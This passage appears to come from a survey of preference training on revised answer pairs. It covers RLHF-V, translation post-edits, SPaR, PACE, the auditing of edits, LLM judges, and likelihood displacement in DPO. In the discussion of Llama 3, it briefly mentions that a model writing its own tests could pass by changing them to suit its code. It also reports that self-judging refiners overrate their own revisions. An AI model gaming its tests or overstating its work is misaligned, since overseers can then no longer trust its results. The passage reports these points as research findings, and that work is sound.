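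$$\frac{\beta}{N}\Big(\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{shared}} d_t \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{changed}} d_t\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of shared tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of changed ones. Dividing by $N$ stops long answers from scoring higher just because they are long. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. In a 90-token answer with 10 changed tokens, $N$ is 130, and the changed tokens carry 38% of the weight instead of 11%.

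People then checked the trained model's answers to 146 questions. The share with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative cut of 34.8%. The abstract gives 34.8% as the cut in hallucination generally, but the share of answers with any kind of hallucination fell by about a quarter, from 74.7% to 55.5%. Yu and colleagues also trained Muffin on an ordinary dataset of questions about images. That step alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1% but left the rate for objects at 34.3%. So the corrections account for about half of the overall improvement and all of the improvement on objects.

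The weighting mattered much less than the data. Plain DPO on the same corrections gave an overall rate of 57.5%, or three more bad answers out of 146 than with the weighting. It did worse on positions and better on numbers.

To compare corrections with ordinary rankings, Yu and colleagues replaced their data with 2,200 human rankings of whole answers, which other researchers had collected for the model LLaVA-RLHF. Hallucinations fell faster with the corrections, and 200 corrected answers did about as well as ten times as many rankings. But the two datasets also had different prompts, and Muffin had not written the ranked answers, so the kind of label may not explain the whole difference.

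It may matter a good deal which model wrote the original answer. When Yu and colleagues used the corrections of Muffin's answers to train LLaVA, a different model, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. They also trained their model to imitate 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its overall hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. It had learned GPT-4V's level of detail without gaining GPT-4V's ability to recognize what is in an image. Correcting a model's own answer avoids this problem because the correction covers only what that answer already addressed.

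### Edited answers in Llama 3.1

Meta made human editing part of a much larger effort to rank answers, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on the Llama 3.1 models. Annotators compared two answers and could then improve the one they preferred, either by editing it directly or by prompting the model to refine it. Some prompts therefore have three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected.

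The chosen and rejected answers form a sampled pair. The edited and chosen answers are close to a revised pair, except that the chosen answer had already won a comparison before it was edited. The edits therefore start from fairly good answers, whose remaining faults are probably subtler than those in RLHF-V. Editing also removes a limit on rankings, which can only put model-written answers at the top.

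### Translators' post-edits as preferences

Companies often have a translator correct a machine translation before publishing it, which produces a "post-edit". The translation industry has collected post-edits for years but usually discards the raw translations. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, kept both and trained on them as preference pairs.

Ordinary rankings are a weak source of preferences for translation. One translation may be more fluent and the other more faithful, and earlier research had found that people's pairwise rankings of translations were less reliable than their ratings on a five-point scale. A post-editor doesn't have to choose between two finished translations. The editor's job is to improve the draft, so the edited version is treated as the preferred one.

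Berger and colleagues used 7,000 post-edits from English into German and 9,290 into Russian. Other systems had produced the drafts, so these pairs are not strictly revisions of the model's own answers. The editors had changed nearly all the German drafts but left 57% of the Russian ones unchanged. Berger and colleagues trained Tower-Base, an open multilingual model, with IPO, a preference loss related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a model that rates translations out of 100.

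| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT on the post-edits | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| SFT, then IPO with an added SFT term | 97.6 | 94.8 |

SFT provided most of the improvement. Preference training then added about half a point in German and about one point in Russian, putting the model slightly above the human post-edits (97.0 in German and 93.8 in Russian). Preference training without SFT did not fix the Russian model. Before training, that model often translated its instructions instead of the source text, and learning to prefer one translation over another does little to correct that error.

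The second stage helps because SFT raises the probability of the draft along with that of the post-edit, since the two share most of their words. In Russian, SFT raised the probability of the drafts more than that of the post-edits, although SFT did not train on the drafts. In German, the model originally assigned the higher average log-probability to the post-edit in 58% of test pairs. This rose to 62% after SFT and to 70% after SFT followed by IPO.

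Berger and colleagues point out that a fixed gap is an awkward target for edited text. If two translations differ only in their last few words, those words have to produce the whole gap, while in two unrelated translations every token can contribute to it.

### Human edits go out of date

Post-edits correct the faults of the system that wrote the draft, so they can become outdated when a company replaces that system. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Amazon in *StalePO*. They wanted to improve GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, with post-edits of older translation systems' output, but the new model's translations were already better than the post-edits in most respects. The editors had corrected the old drafts rather than translating from scratch, so much of the old wording remained. In the Hindi data, 55% of the post-edits were closer to the old system's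 draft than to the new model's translation, and 24% were closer to the new model's.

Dhaipule and colleagues measured the share of translations that passed all of seven quality checks. DPO had almost no effect, changing the share by −0.4 percentage points with 24,000 Hindi pairs and −0.2 with 10,000 Turkish pairs. SFT on the Hindi post-edits raised it by 1.8 points. The edits still contained useful information, mainly about style. A loss that lowered the probability of both answers in each pair, while holding the model's own translations in place, raised the share by 14.9 points in Hindi and 4.6 in Turkish. Professional translators who checked part of the Hindi output found a gain of 13.8 points and a small loss of accuracy.

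One of the main drawbacks of human revision is that a dataset of corrections loses value each time the policy improves. A company that translates millions of segments a month cannot pay for a new set with every upgrade.

### Searching for a refinement

A policy can make new revisions of its own answers whenever it changes, but training a model on its own output can easily teach it nothing new. Meta found that its largest Llama 3 model did not improve when trained on programs it had written, and sometimes got worse. Meta fixed this by running the programs and, when one failed, giving the model the error message so it could try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Meta discarded the programs that still failed and used the rest for SFT. However, the model had also written the tests, so it could still pass by changing them to suit its program.

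Most instructions do not come with tests, so *SPAR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the model act as the judge instead. The paper gives the example of a request for a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details". If the policy writes two stories independently, one might retell Little Red Riding Hood and leave out the sentence, while the other retells Hansel and Gretel and includes it. The pair is labeled correctly, but almost all the differences between the stories are irrelevant to the instruction. A refined pair would tell the same story and differ only in the ending.

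SPaR uses two copies of one model. The actor writes answers, and the refiner judges and revises them. Each round has four steps.

1. The actor answers each of 10,000 prompts several times.
2. The refiner judges each answer five times, and the majority decides whether it follows the instruction.
3. For each failure, the refiner writes several revisions and judges those too. If none succeeds, it revises the revisions, so the attempts form a tree. The search ends when a revision passes or the budget of 15 attempts runs out.
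4. The original failure becomes the rejected answer and the successful revision becomes the preferred one. The actor trains on about 5,000 such pairs with DPO and a small SFT term, and the refiner trains by imitating its own successful judgments and revisions.

Tree search produced more successful revisions than simpler methods. GPT-4o judged a single revision successful in 69.5% of 200 test cases. Revising each result in turn raised this only to 71.0%, and picking the best of several independent revisions gave 74.0%. Tree search with the same budget reached 79.0%.

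Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds and measured the results on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 77.9% and scored 80.3%, 81.1% and 81.8% after the three rounds, finishing just above GPT-4 Turbo's 81.3%. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 83.4% to 86.1%. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved far more, from 57.5% to 75.5%, but almost half of that gain came from an initial stage of SFT on answers by GPT-4o-Mini.

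### Refined pairs against independent samples

Cheng and colleagues tested their central claim with two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to write a given number of letters, such as twelve a's, in upper or lower case. The rejected answer was always in lower case and had the wrong number of letters. The preferred answer was also in lower case in the refined pairs, but in capitals in the mixed-case pairs. Models trained on the mixed-case pairs quickly learned to write capitals, but they didn't learn to count as well as models trained on the refined pairs.

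The other task was to write a story with a given first and last sentence. The rejected story lacked one of the two sentences. The preferred story was either the same story with the missing sentence restored or a different story that contained both. Training on pairs made from the same story raised accuracy, while training on pairs of different stories lowered it below its starting level.

In the letters test, the policy learned a consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, as one would expect from the loss. The story test is more surprising because no obvious pattern like capital letters separates the preferred stories from the rejected ones, yet the irrelevant variation was enough to make training harmful. Both tests deliberately exaggerate the problem, and real sampled pairs are less extreme. In the SPaR data, the two answers in a refined pair had an average text similarity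 of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for independently sampled pairs.

The effect on real instructions was smaller. When Cheng and colleagues removed refinement from the full method, the share of IFEval prompts that the model followed completely fell by 2.6 points, or 14 of 541 prompts. The sampling error on a single score is about 1.8 points. On FollowBench, which covers vaguer requirements such as style, the drop was 3.1 points. Together, the two drops are decent evidence that refinement helps, though neither would be convincing alone.

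Cheng and colleagues also compared SPaR with self-rewarding and meta-rewarding, two methods in which a model ranks its own independent samples. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these methods reached 79.3% and 79.9% on IFEval, against 81.8% for SPaR. Not all of this gap is due to the pairs. In the other two methods, the model that writes the answers is also trained on examples of judging, while SPaR uses a separate copy of the model for that training. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training on judging makes a model worse at following instructions.

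### Correcting only when sampling fails

In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the known one, so the policy does not have to judge itself. Developers usually sample many solutions to each problem and use this check to pair a correct one with an incorrect one, which can take 16 or more attempts on hard problems. PACE, a method that Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mining or Synthesis?*, samples two solutions per problem.

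If both solutions are correct, PACE skips the problem. If only one is correct, the two form an ordinary sampled pair. If both are wrong, PACE gives the policy the problem, one of its failed solutions and the correct final answer, and has it write a new solution. PACE then removes the final answer from this new solution and has the policy finish it again from the reasoning alone. If the policy reaches the correct answer, PACE uses the new solution as the preferred one and the failed solution to which the policy assigned the higher probability as the rejected one.

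The correction prompt includes no instruction to keep changes small, so these revisions are looser than those in CLAIR or SPaR. The two solutions are still very close in meaning, with an average similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical.

If both attempts fail on a share $f$ of the problems, PACE generates $2 + f$ solutions per problem on average, not counting the final check. This is at most 3, compared with 16 for heavy sampling. PACE took about a fifth of the time of 16-fold sampling on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and about a quarter on Qwen3-8B. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks after four rounds of training.

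| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 samples | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 4 samples | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 samples | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| 16 samples | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| PACE | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

PACE matches or beats 16 samples on two of the models and falls slightly behind on Qwen3-4B. The comparison with two samples is more informative, because PACE does the same sampling and adds only the corrections. The corrections add between 0.5 and 0.9 points, while scores varied by up to 0.8 points between repeated runs, so the gain is small, but it appears in all three models. Extra sampling improved scores very little, which makes its results easy to match with little compute.

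That did not always hold. In one setup with Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, accuracy rose steadily from 33.7% with two samples to 36.3% with 16, while PACE reached only 34.1%. When the same model reasoned at length before answering, PACE tied with the best sampling result at 40.6%. These runs used a single round of training and fewer problems.

Corrections have the clear advantage of keeping hard problems in the dataset. If each pair comes from two sampled answers, a problem that the policy always gets wrong yields no pair. Meta ran into the same difficulty with code when a strict quality filter removed so many hard prompts that benchmark scores fell. The scores recovered only after Meta revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

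### Lucky guesses and false reasoning

Sampling until a solution passes the answer checker can let in flawed solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Rao and colleagues had three mathematicians review solutions by Qwen3-8B that the checker had accepted. For problems where it took only two attempts to get both a right and a wrong answer, 28% of the accepted solutions were unsound. The share rose to 35% where it took three or four attempts, and to 49% where it took five to eight. Heavy sampling therefore adds many preferred answers that have unsound reasoning but a correct final result.

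A policy that already has the answer can go wrong in a different way, by writing whatever steps lead to that answer. Rao and colleagues print a correction by Llama-3.1-8B in which the model derives $b = -1$ and $2b = a$, then concludes that $a = 2$. The second equation should have been $2b = -a$, so the model dropped a minus sign and then restored it in the conclusion without comment.

Without the final check, accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22.2% to 21.0%. It fell further, to 18.0%, almost back to its starting level, when the policy was given only the correct answer and not its own failed solution. Both results are below the 21.7% reached with two samples and no corrections, so training on poor corrections was worse than using none.

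The check also protects against errors in the answer key. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the known answers with zero. PACE showed the policy these wrong answers and prompted it for solutions that reached them, but the check rejected most of those solutions. After four rounds, accuracy was 20.4% with PACE, compared with 19.1% for 16 samples and 12.7% for two.

### What each reviser costs and gets wrong

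Human revisers are the most expensive, and there are often too few of them. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) had enough post-edits to train on for English and German, but not for other language pairs. Meta turned to generated data for code partly because it was cheaper and did not depend on the annotators' programming skill. Jiang and colleagues' figures show that revisions by a stronger model cost far less than human ones.

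Self-revision needs no outside reviser once it is running, but it can use a lot of computation. SPaR tried an average of 3.7 revisions per failed answer and judged each one five times, so a pair took nearly 20 judgments on average. For models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues also relied on a stronger model at the start, training the refiner on about 9,000 judgments and 3,000 minimal revisions by GPT-4o-Mini. They skipped this step only for the 70-billion-parameter model.

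People also tend to change too little when they revise, while models tend to change too much, in translation as well as in code. People keep the draft's phrasing when it is passable, as the Amazon data shows, and this limits how good the preferred answer can be. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human post-editors altered 52% of the segments in a draft, while language models doing the same job rewrote between 87% and 99%. The models left stiff, overly literal passages alone and rewrote the freer ones, while the human editors were more likely to revise the literal passages.

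*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) found that, in seven language pairs, the model's edits were spread over the whole text rather than concentrated on the words it had been unsure of. A word's probability in the draft barely predicted whether the revision would change it. Human edits therefore come closer to the small differences that revised pairs are meant to have.

In self-revision, the policy can overrate its own revisions. After three rounds of SPaR, the refiner judged that 90.5% of its revisions followed the instruction, while GPT-4o accepted 79.0%. Search made this worse, since when the refiner's first revision counted as final, its own estimate was 65.0%, lower than GPT-4o's 69.5%. Searching until a revision passes selects for good revisions, but also for bad ones that the judge wrongly accepts. If GPT-4o is right, about a fifth of the refined answers still broke the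 instruction, and DPO would treat them as preferred.

People have blind spots too, but theirs are less likely to match the policy's. A model that miscounts the chairs in a photograph will probably miscount them again when it checks its answer, while a person can just count them. Self-revision is most useful where a program can run the code or compare the final answer, because the policy then has an outside check as well.

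## Checking the pairs before training

The revised answer in a pair counts as the preferred one even if it is worse, so a developer should check the pairs before training on them. A program can measure the size of a change within milliseconds, but it takes a judge, a test or a careful reader to tell whether the change improved the answer and whether the answer needed changing at all.

### Measuring the size of an edit

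The Jaccard similarity of two answers is the number of distinct tokens they share, divided by the number of distinct tokens that appear in either. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of tokens,

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of one text and the first $j$ of the other. A program fills in a table of these values using the rule

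$$D(i,j) = \min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if they don't. The last entry in the table is the distance between the full texts.

Suppose the policy writes "The museum has two cafes and closes at five", but the museum has three cafes. One reviser only changes "two" to "three". Treating each word as a token, the two sentences each have nine distinct words and share eight, so their Jaccard similarity is 8/10, or 0.80. The character edit distance is 4, because "two" and "three" share only their first letter. Another reviser writes "The museum boasts three charming cafes and closes at five". The similarity to the policy's sentence falls to 7/12, or 0.58, and the distance rises to 17.

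Jaccard similarity ignores order and repetition, so "The Moon orbits the Earth" and "The Earth orbits the Moon" score 1. Edit distance depends on order, but letters can match by accident. Turning "has two" into "boasts three charming" takes 17 edits rather than 21 only because the "a", the "s", the space and the "t" happen to line up. Neither measure tracks meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence but takes only four character edits. Nor does either measure track similarity in the policy's internal representations, which also affects training.

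Raw edit distance also grows with the length of the text. To correct for this in their study of code repairs, Zhu and colleagues count edits in tokens and divide by the length of the longer text. They then subtract the same figure for the smallest possible repair to get the excess. For the second museum revision, the excess is 3/10 − 1/9, or about 0.19, which is nearly equal to the average they found for models that weren't instructed to preserve the code. Three developers also compared 100 pairs of working repairs to judge which was more faithful to the original. In the cases where they reached a decision, the measure matched the majority's choice 97% of the time.

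### How close the CLAIR pairs are

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report both measures for their four datasets, with Jaccard similarity in percent and edit distance in characters.

| Pairs | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Revised (CLAIR) | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| On-policy sampled | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Off-policy sampled | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Stronger-model | 24.35 | 1,607 |

The CLAIR paper describes its method's lead as a wide margin. That is fair in comparison with the stronger-model pairs, but the revised pairs are only slightly closer than two independent answers from the policy, with a similarity 4 points higher and an edit distance 12% lower. If both answers in a pair have the same number of distinct tokens, a similarity of 43% means that they share about 60% of them, compared with 56% for the on-policy pairs. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to copy everything it did not correct,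 yet by this estimate about 40% of the distinct tokens in a typical revision were new.

The on-policy pairs are probably so close because a model reuses much of its outline and vocabulary when it answers the same prompt twice. The off-policy pairs share the fewest tokens but have a lower edit distance than the on-policy ones, most likely because their answers are shorter, which leaves less text to change.

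The table doesn't show where the edits fall. A revised pair that is identical for 200 tokens could have the same Jaccard similarity as a sampled pair that diverges at the third word. Shared tokens cancel exactly in DPO only before the first difference, so the position of the first changed token is also worth recording.

### Auditing a pair by hand

A reader can check whether each edit was necessary by asking what was wrong with the original at that point. Here is that check applied to the second museum revision.

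| Change | Fault in the original | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| "two" to "three" | Wrong number | Yes |
| "has" to "boasts" | None | No |
| "charming" added | None | No, and nothing supports it |

The Paris restaurant example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues gives much the same result. The reviser corrected a real counting mistake in the second line, but also changed or added a good deal of wording elsewhere unnecessarily. Training on this pair therefore teaches the policy to reword its answers as well as to count.

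Nobody can audit 29,000 pairs like this, though a sample of fifty would reveal most of a reviser's habits. A written reason for each change helps with checking the rest. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked people to edit model answers according to other people's feedback, but in the early stages many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought best. The editors also had to summarize their changes, and a language model compared the summaries with the feedback to find comments they had not acted on.

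CLAIR's reviser already writes out its reasoning before it edits, so a similar comparison could flag changed passages that are not covered in that reasoning. It would miss needless changes that the reviser had described as improvements.

### How much models over-edit

Telling models to make minimal edits helps, but current models still change much more than they need to. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tests this with programs that contain one to four single-line bugs. In the main test, all nine models were told to make minimal edits. The benchmark measures precision, the share of edited lines that the fixes needed, with some allowance for slightly longer fixes. No model's precision exceeded 72%. GPT-5.1-Codex produced programs that passed the tests 76% of the time, but its precision was only 40%. Letting models run the tests and try again raised the pass rates but not the precision.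 The benchmark leaves out programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly, so these figures are somewhat worse than they would be on ordinary bugs.

When a model corrects prose, asking it for minimal edits can make it miss more real errors. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models on correcting the grammar of English learners' essays. When simply asked to fix the errors, the models made many needless changes. An instruction to make minimal edits raised the precision of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 45% to 56%, but the share of real errors it corrected fell from 47% to 28%. This share fell by 6 to 22 points across the seven models. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt recovered part of the loss for six of them.

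When revising answers to make pairs, missing some errors is often better than making needless edits, because a missed error appears in both answers and its effect mostly cancels, while the effect of a needless edit does not. This no longer holds when the reviser misses the main fault.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker evidence of over-editing than it appears to. It reports that models shifted the meaning of student essays even under a "minimal" instruction, but that prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep a similar word count. The paper's request to revise for grammar is a fairer test. GPT-5 mini shifted the meaning by 0.013 on the paper's scale when given only that request, and by 0.042 when it also received an expert's comments on the essay. Comments about content seem to lead to changes in content, which is a reason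 to give a reviser only the criteria that matter.

How much a model edits also depends on who wrote the original. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) found that models make more and larger edits to another model's code than to their own. Vaughan (2026), who summarizes the paper, reports the effect in 14 of 16 pairings, with an increase of up to 14%. When a stronger model revises the policy's answers, it is always editing another model's text.

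### Checking that the revision is better

A small edit is useful only if it improves the answer, so the next check is to have a judge compare the two versions. The judge should be a different model from the reviser, should not be told which answer is the revision, and should be able to call the two equal. The instructions in *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) would suit revised pairs well. Its judge receives anonymous texts in shuffled order and counts an edit as an improvement only if it makes a net correction and preserves the intent. Cosmetic changes count as "same".

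Shuffling stops the revision from always appearing in the same place, but a single verdict may still depend on position. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured this by judging 1,120 pairs in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent in 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge and in 76% with Llama3-8B-Instruct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the usual remedy, which is to judge every pair in both orders and treat a disagreement as a tie. A developer would then drop the tied pairs.

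A judge's verdict can be consistent and still wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges picked the correct answer in 60–69% of the pairs where the order of the answers didn't affect the verdict, compared with 47–51% where it did. Verdicts can also vary when the order stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated identical comparisons ten times with the randomness setting at zero, and one judge's verdicts still varied on about 21% of the items. Revised pairs may be harder to judge than the pairs in these tests because the two answers are nearly identical.

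The larger problem is that judges tend to like needless edits. They favor longer answers, so a judge might well prefer an answer saying that a museum "boasts three charming cafes" to one saying that it has three cafes. A revision that passes this check is probably no worse than the original, but passing is only weak evidence that the revision changed only what it should.

Where a test or a known answer exists, it is better evidence than a judge. The developer should check both versions against it, expecting the original to fail and the revision to pass. If both pass, the original had no fault that the test can detect, and the pair may teach only style. But *Precise Debugging Benchmark* estimates that 1.85% of the repairs that pass its tests are still wrong. Tests also don't penalize over-editing, so a 60-line rewrite passes as easily as a one-line fix. Rao and colleagues found that in mathematics,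 a correct final answer can follow from unsound reasoning.

### Length and new errors

A length limit like CLAIR's removes the revisions that went badly wrong, but it doesn't catch a small, consistent difference, such as every revision being 10% longer than the original. The developer should also apply Curci and colleagues' test to length, by checking that the revision is longer in about half the pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO on the CLAIR pairs lengthened the policy's answers by 966 characters on average, compared with 341 for the on-policy sampled pairs. This suggests that the revisions tended to be longer, though training can lengthen answers for other reasons. Even a dataset balanced for length can have subtler stylistic patterns, which a classifier trained to tell preferred answers from rejected ones may detect.

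Change in length is a poor guide to the quality of any one edit. In the HelpSteer3 data, good edits added an average of 33 characters and bad edits removed an average of 122, but the standard deviations were 727 and 804. The two groups overlap too much for any length cutoff to separate them.

The next check is for errors that the reviser introduced. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulates long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, and the best models tested had corrupted about 25% of the content after 20 interactions. If the damage built up at an even rate, each interaction would corrupt about 1.4%. But the errors were sparse and severe, so most single revisions could be clean and a few badly wrong. Models also add unwanted information. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), models rewrote citizens' contributions to public consultations to make them clearer. Human annotators'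 corrections brought the rewrites closer to the originals, which suggests that the annotators removed material the models had added.

The practical way to look for new errors is to list the changed passages and verify every factual claim in them. This is much less work than checking the whole answer, but it can miss a contradiction between a changed sentence and an unchanged one. A reader also needs to look at what the reviser deleted, because a deleted warning won't appear among the claims to verify. A model that does this checking may share the reviser's gaps in knowledge.

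### Rejecting and re-running revisions

The last step is to filter out revisions that change too much. A developer could set a maximum edit distance and apply it before running a judge, since computing the distance takes very little compute. Choosing the limit is harder. *Causal Edit Serialization* accepts an edit only if it affects one region and the characters removed and inserted total at most four. Otherwise, it returns the original text. With these limits and a minimum for the model's confidence, 880 of 5,000 outputs contained a change. A limit this strict is reasonable for typing errors, but it would reject even the minimal museum correction, which removes two characters and inserts four.

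Any fixed limit also discards some good revisions. When Zhu and colleagues audited 100 unusually large code repairs, about 82% of those they could classify contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. A limit also skews the dataset toward small faults, because an answer built on a false premise needs more rewriting than one with a wrong date. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by excluding answers that most annotators had rated as perfect, which need no editing, or as useless, which need replacing.

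If one revision is bad, the developer can generate several and keep the one closest to the original instead of dropping the prompt. *RePair* (2026) does this when it builds training data for search systems. The developer has to check for improvement before choosing the closest revision, because the closest possible revision is an unchanged copy. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained a model on human edits and found that it often returned the original answer unchanged.

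Another option is to compare the candidates edit by edit. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) keeps only the edits that appear in a majority of a model's attempts. Most attempts at the museum sentence would correct the number, and few would add "charming". But voting can't remove an unwanted edit that appears in most of the attempts.

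Having a model trim an over-edited answer seems to work less well. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) gave several older GPT models both the original and over-corrected sentences and asked them to find a balance, but overall accuracy fell. Newer models may do better, but starting again from the original is safer.

Retries also need a limit. *MemMend* (2026), a system that revises answers to questions about stored conversations, allows one retry after an invalid edit and then keeps the original answer. A preference dataset would lose the pair in that case, because it would have no valid revision to compare with the original. If difficult prompts fail these checks more often, the final dataset will be easier than the original prompt set.

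## How training on similar answers can lower the probability of the better one

Training on a revised pair that passes all of these checks can still make the policy less likely to give the better answer. DPO rewards only a wider gap between the likelihoods of the two answers, and training can widen that gap by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

Suppose the preferred answer starts with a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one with −52, and training lowers them to −55 and −70. The gap has grown by 13, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 1.3 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.24. The policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred answer, but a chart of the loss would show only the improvement.

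Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so other answers must gain the probability that the preferred answers lose. Displacement is benign if those other answers are about as good as the preferred one, for example if they paraphrase it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In mathematics, almost any displacement is harmful because few answers are correct.

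### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. Each prompt contained a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in a single token. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten different prompts. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged across the runs.

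| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |

A larger drop in probability isn't necessarily more harmful. Llama-3-8B's largest drop was harmless because the probability of "Yes" moved to other spellings, such as "yes" in lower case. The drop for "Sure" was smaller but did more harm, because some of the probability moved to "No" and "Never".

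The same thing happened in models trained without SFT, and with IPO instead of DPO. Earlier explanations attributed it to the SFT stage, long answers or conflicts between training examples, but it can happen without any of them.

The way a model chooses a token explains why the better answer can become less probable. The model computes a hidden embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and compares it with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the token's score. Preference training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

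In a made-up example, each token has two numbers, the first for how affirmative the word is and the second for how emphatic it is. "No" is (−2, 0), "Never" is (−3, 1) and "Yes" is (2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), and one step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both because "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves towards "Yes".

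The example leaves out the changes that training makes to the token vectors, which push the preferred token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changed only the token vectors and not the hidden embedding, the preferred token's probability would never fall in this setting.

### The CHES score

For longer answers, displacement also depends on how similar the hidden embeddings of the two answers are. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h_k(y)$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of answer $y$. Then

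$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k(y_w),\; \sum_k h_k(y_l) \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k(y_w) \Big\|^2$$

where the angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The score is high when the summed embeddings of the rejected answer match those of the preferred answer at least as well as the preferred answer's match themselves.

The CHES score simplifies an exact result. Razin and colleagues worked out how fast the preferred answer's log-probability changes at any moment of training, treating every hidden embedding as a free parameter. In their result, each pair of token positions contributes an inner product multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients were positive in real models, so the CHES score sets them all to one.

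To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They then trained a model with DPO on each set. In all three models, preferred answers consistently lost more probability as the CHES score rose, though they gained probability on the sets with low scores.

Ranking the same data by edit distance did not identify the examples that lower the preferred answer's probability. Preferred answers gained probability in almost every set, and the few losses were small. Ranking by the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings worked no better.

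CHES is also flawed, because it partly measures answer length. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models point in broadly similar directions, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the first part of the formula. Razin and colleagues therefore also define a length-normalized version, which replaces each sum with an average.

### Training to refuse, with the opposite result

In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had a model answer each one twice. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. If both were refusals or neither was, they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. They then trained the original model on these pairs with DPO.

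Training was meant to increase refusals, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another made refusals in general less likely, much as training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" had made "Yes" more likely.

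Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop, as did training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The second remedy raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again beyond that.

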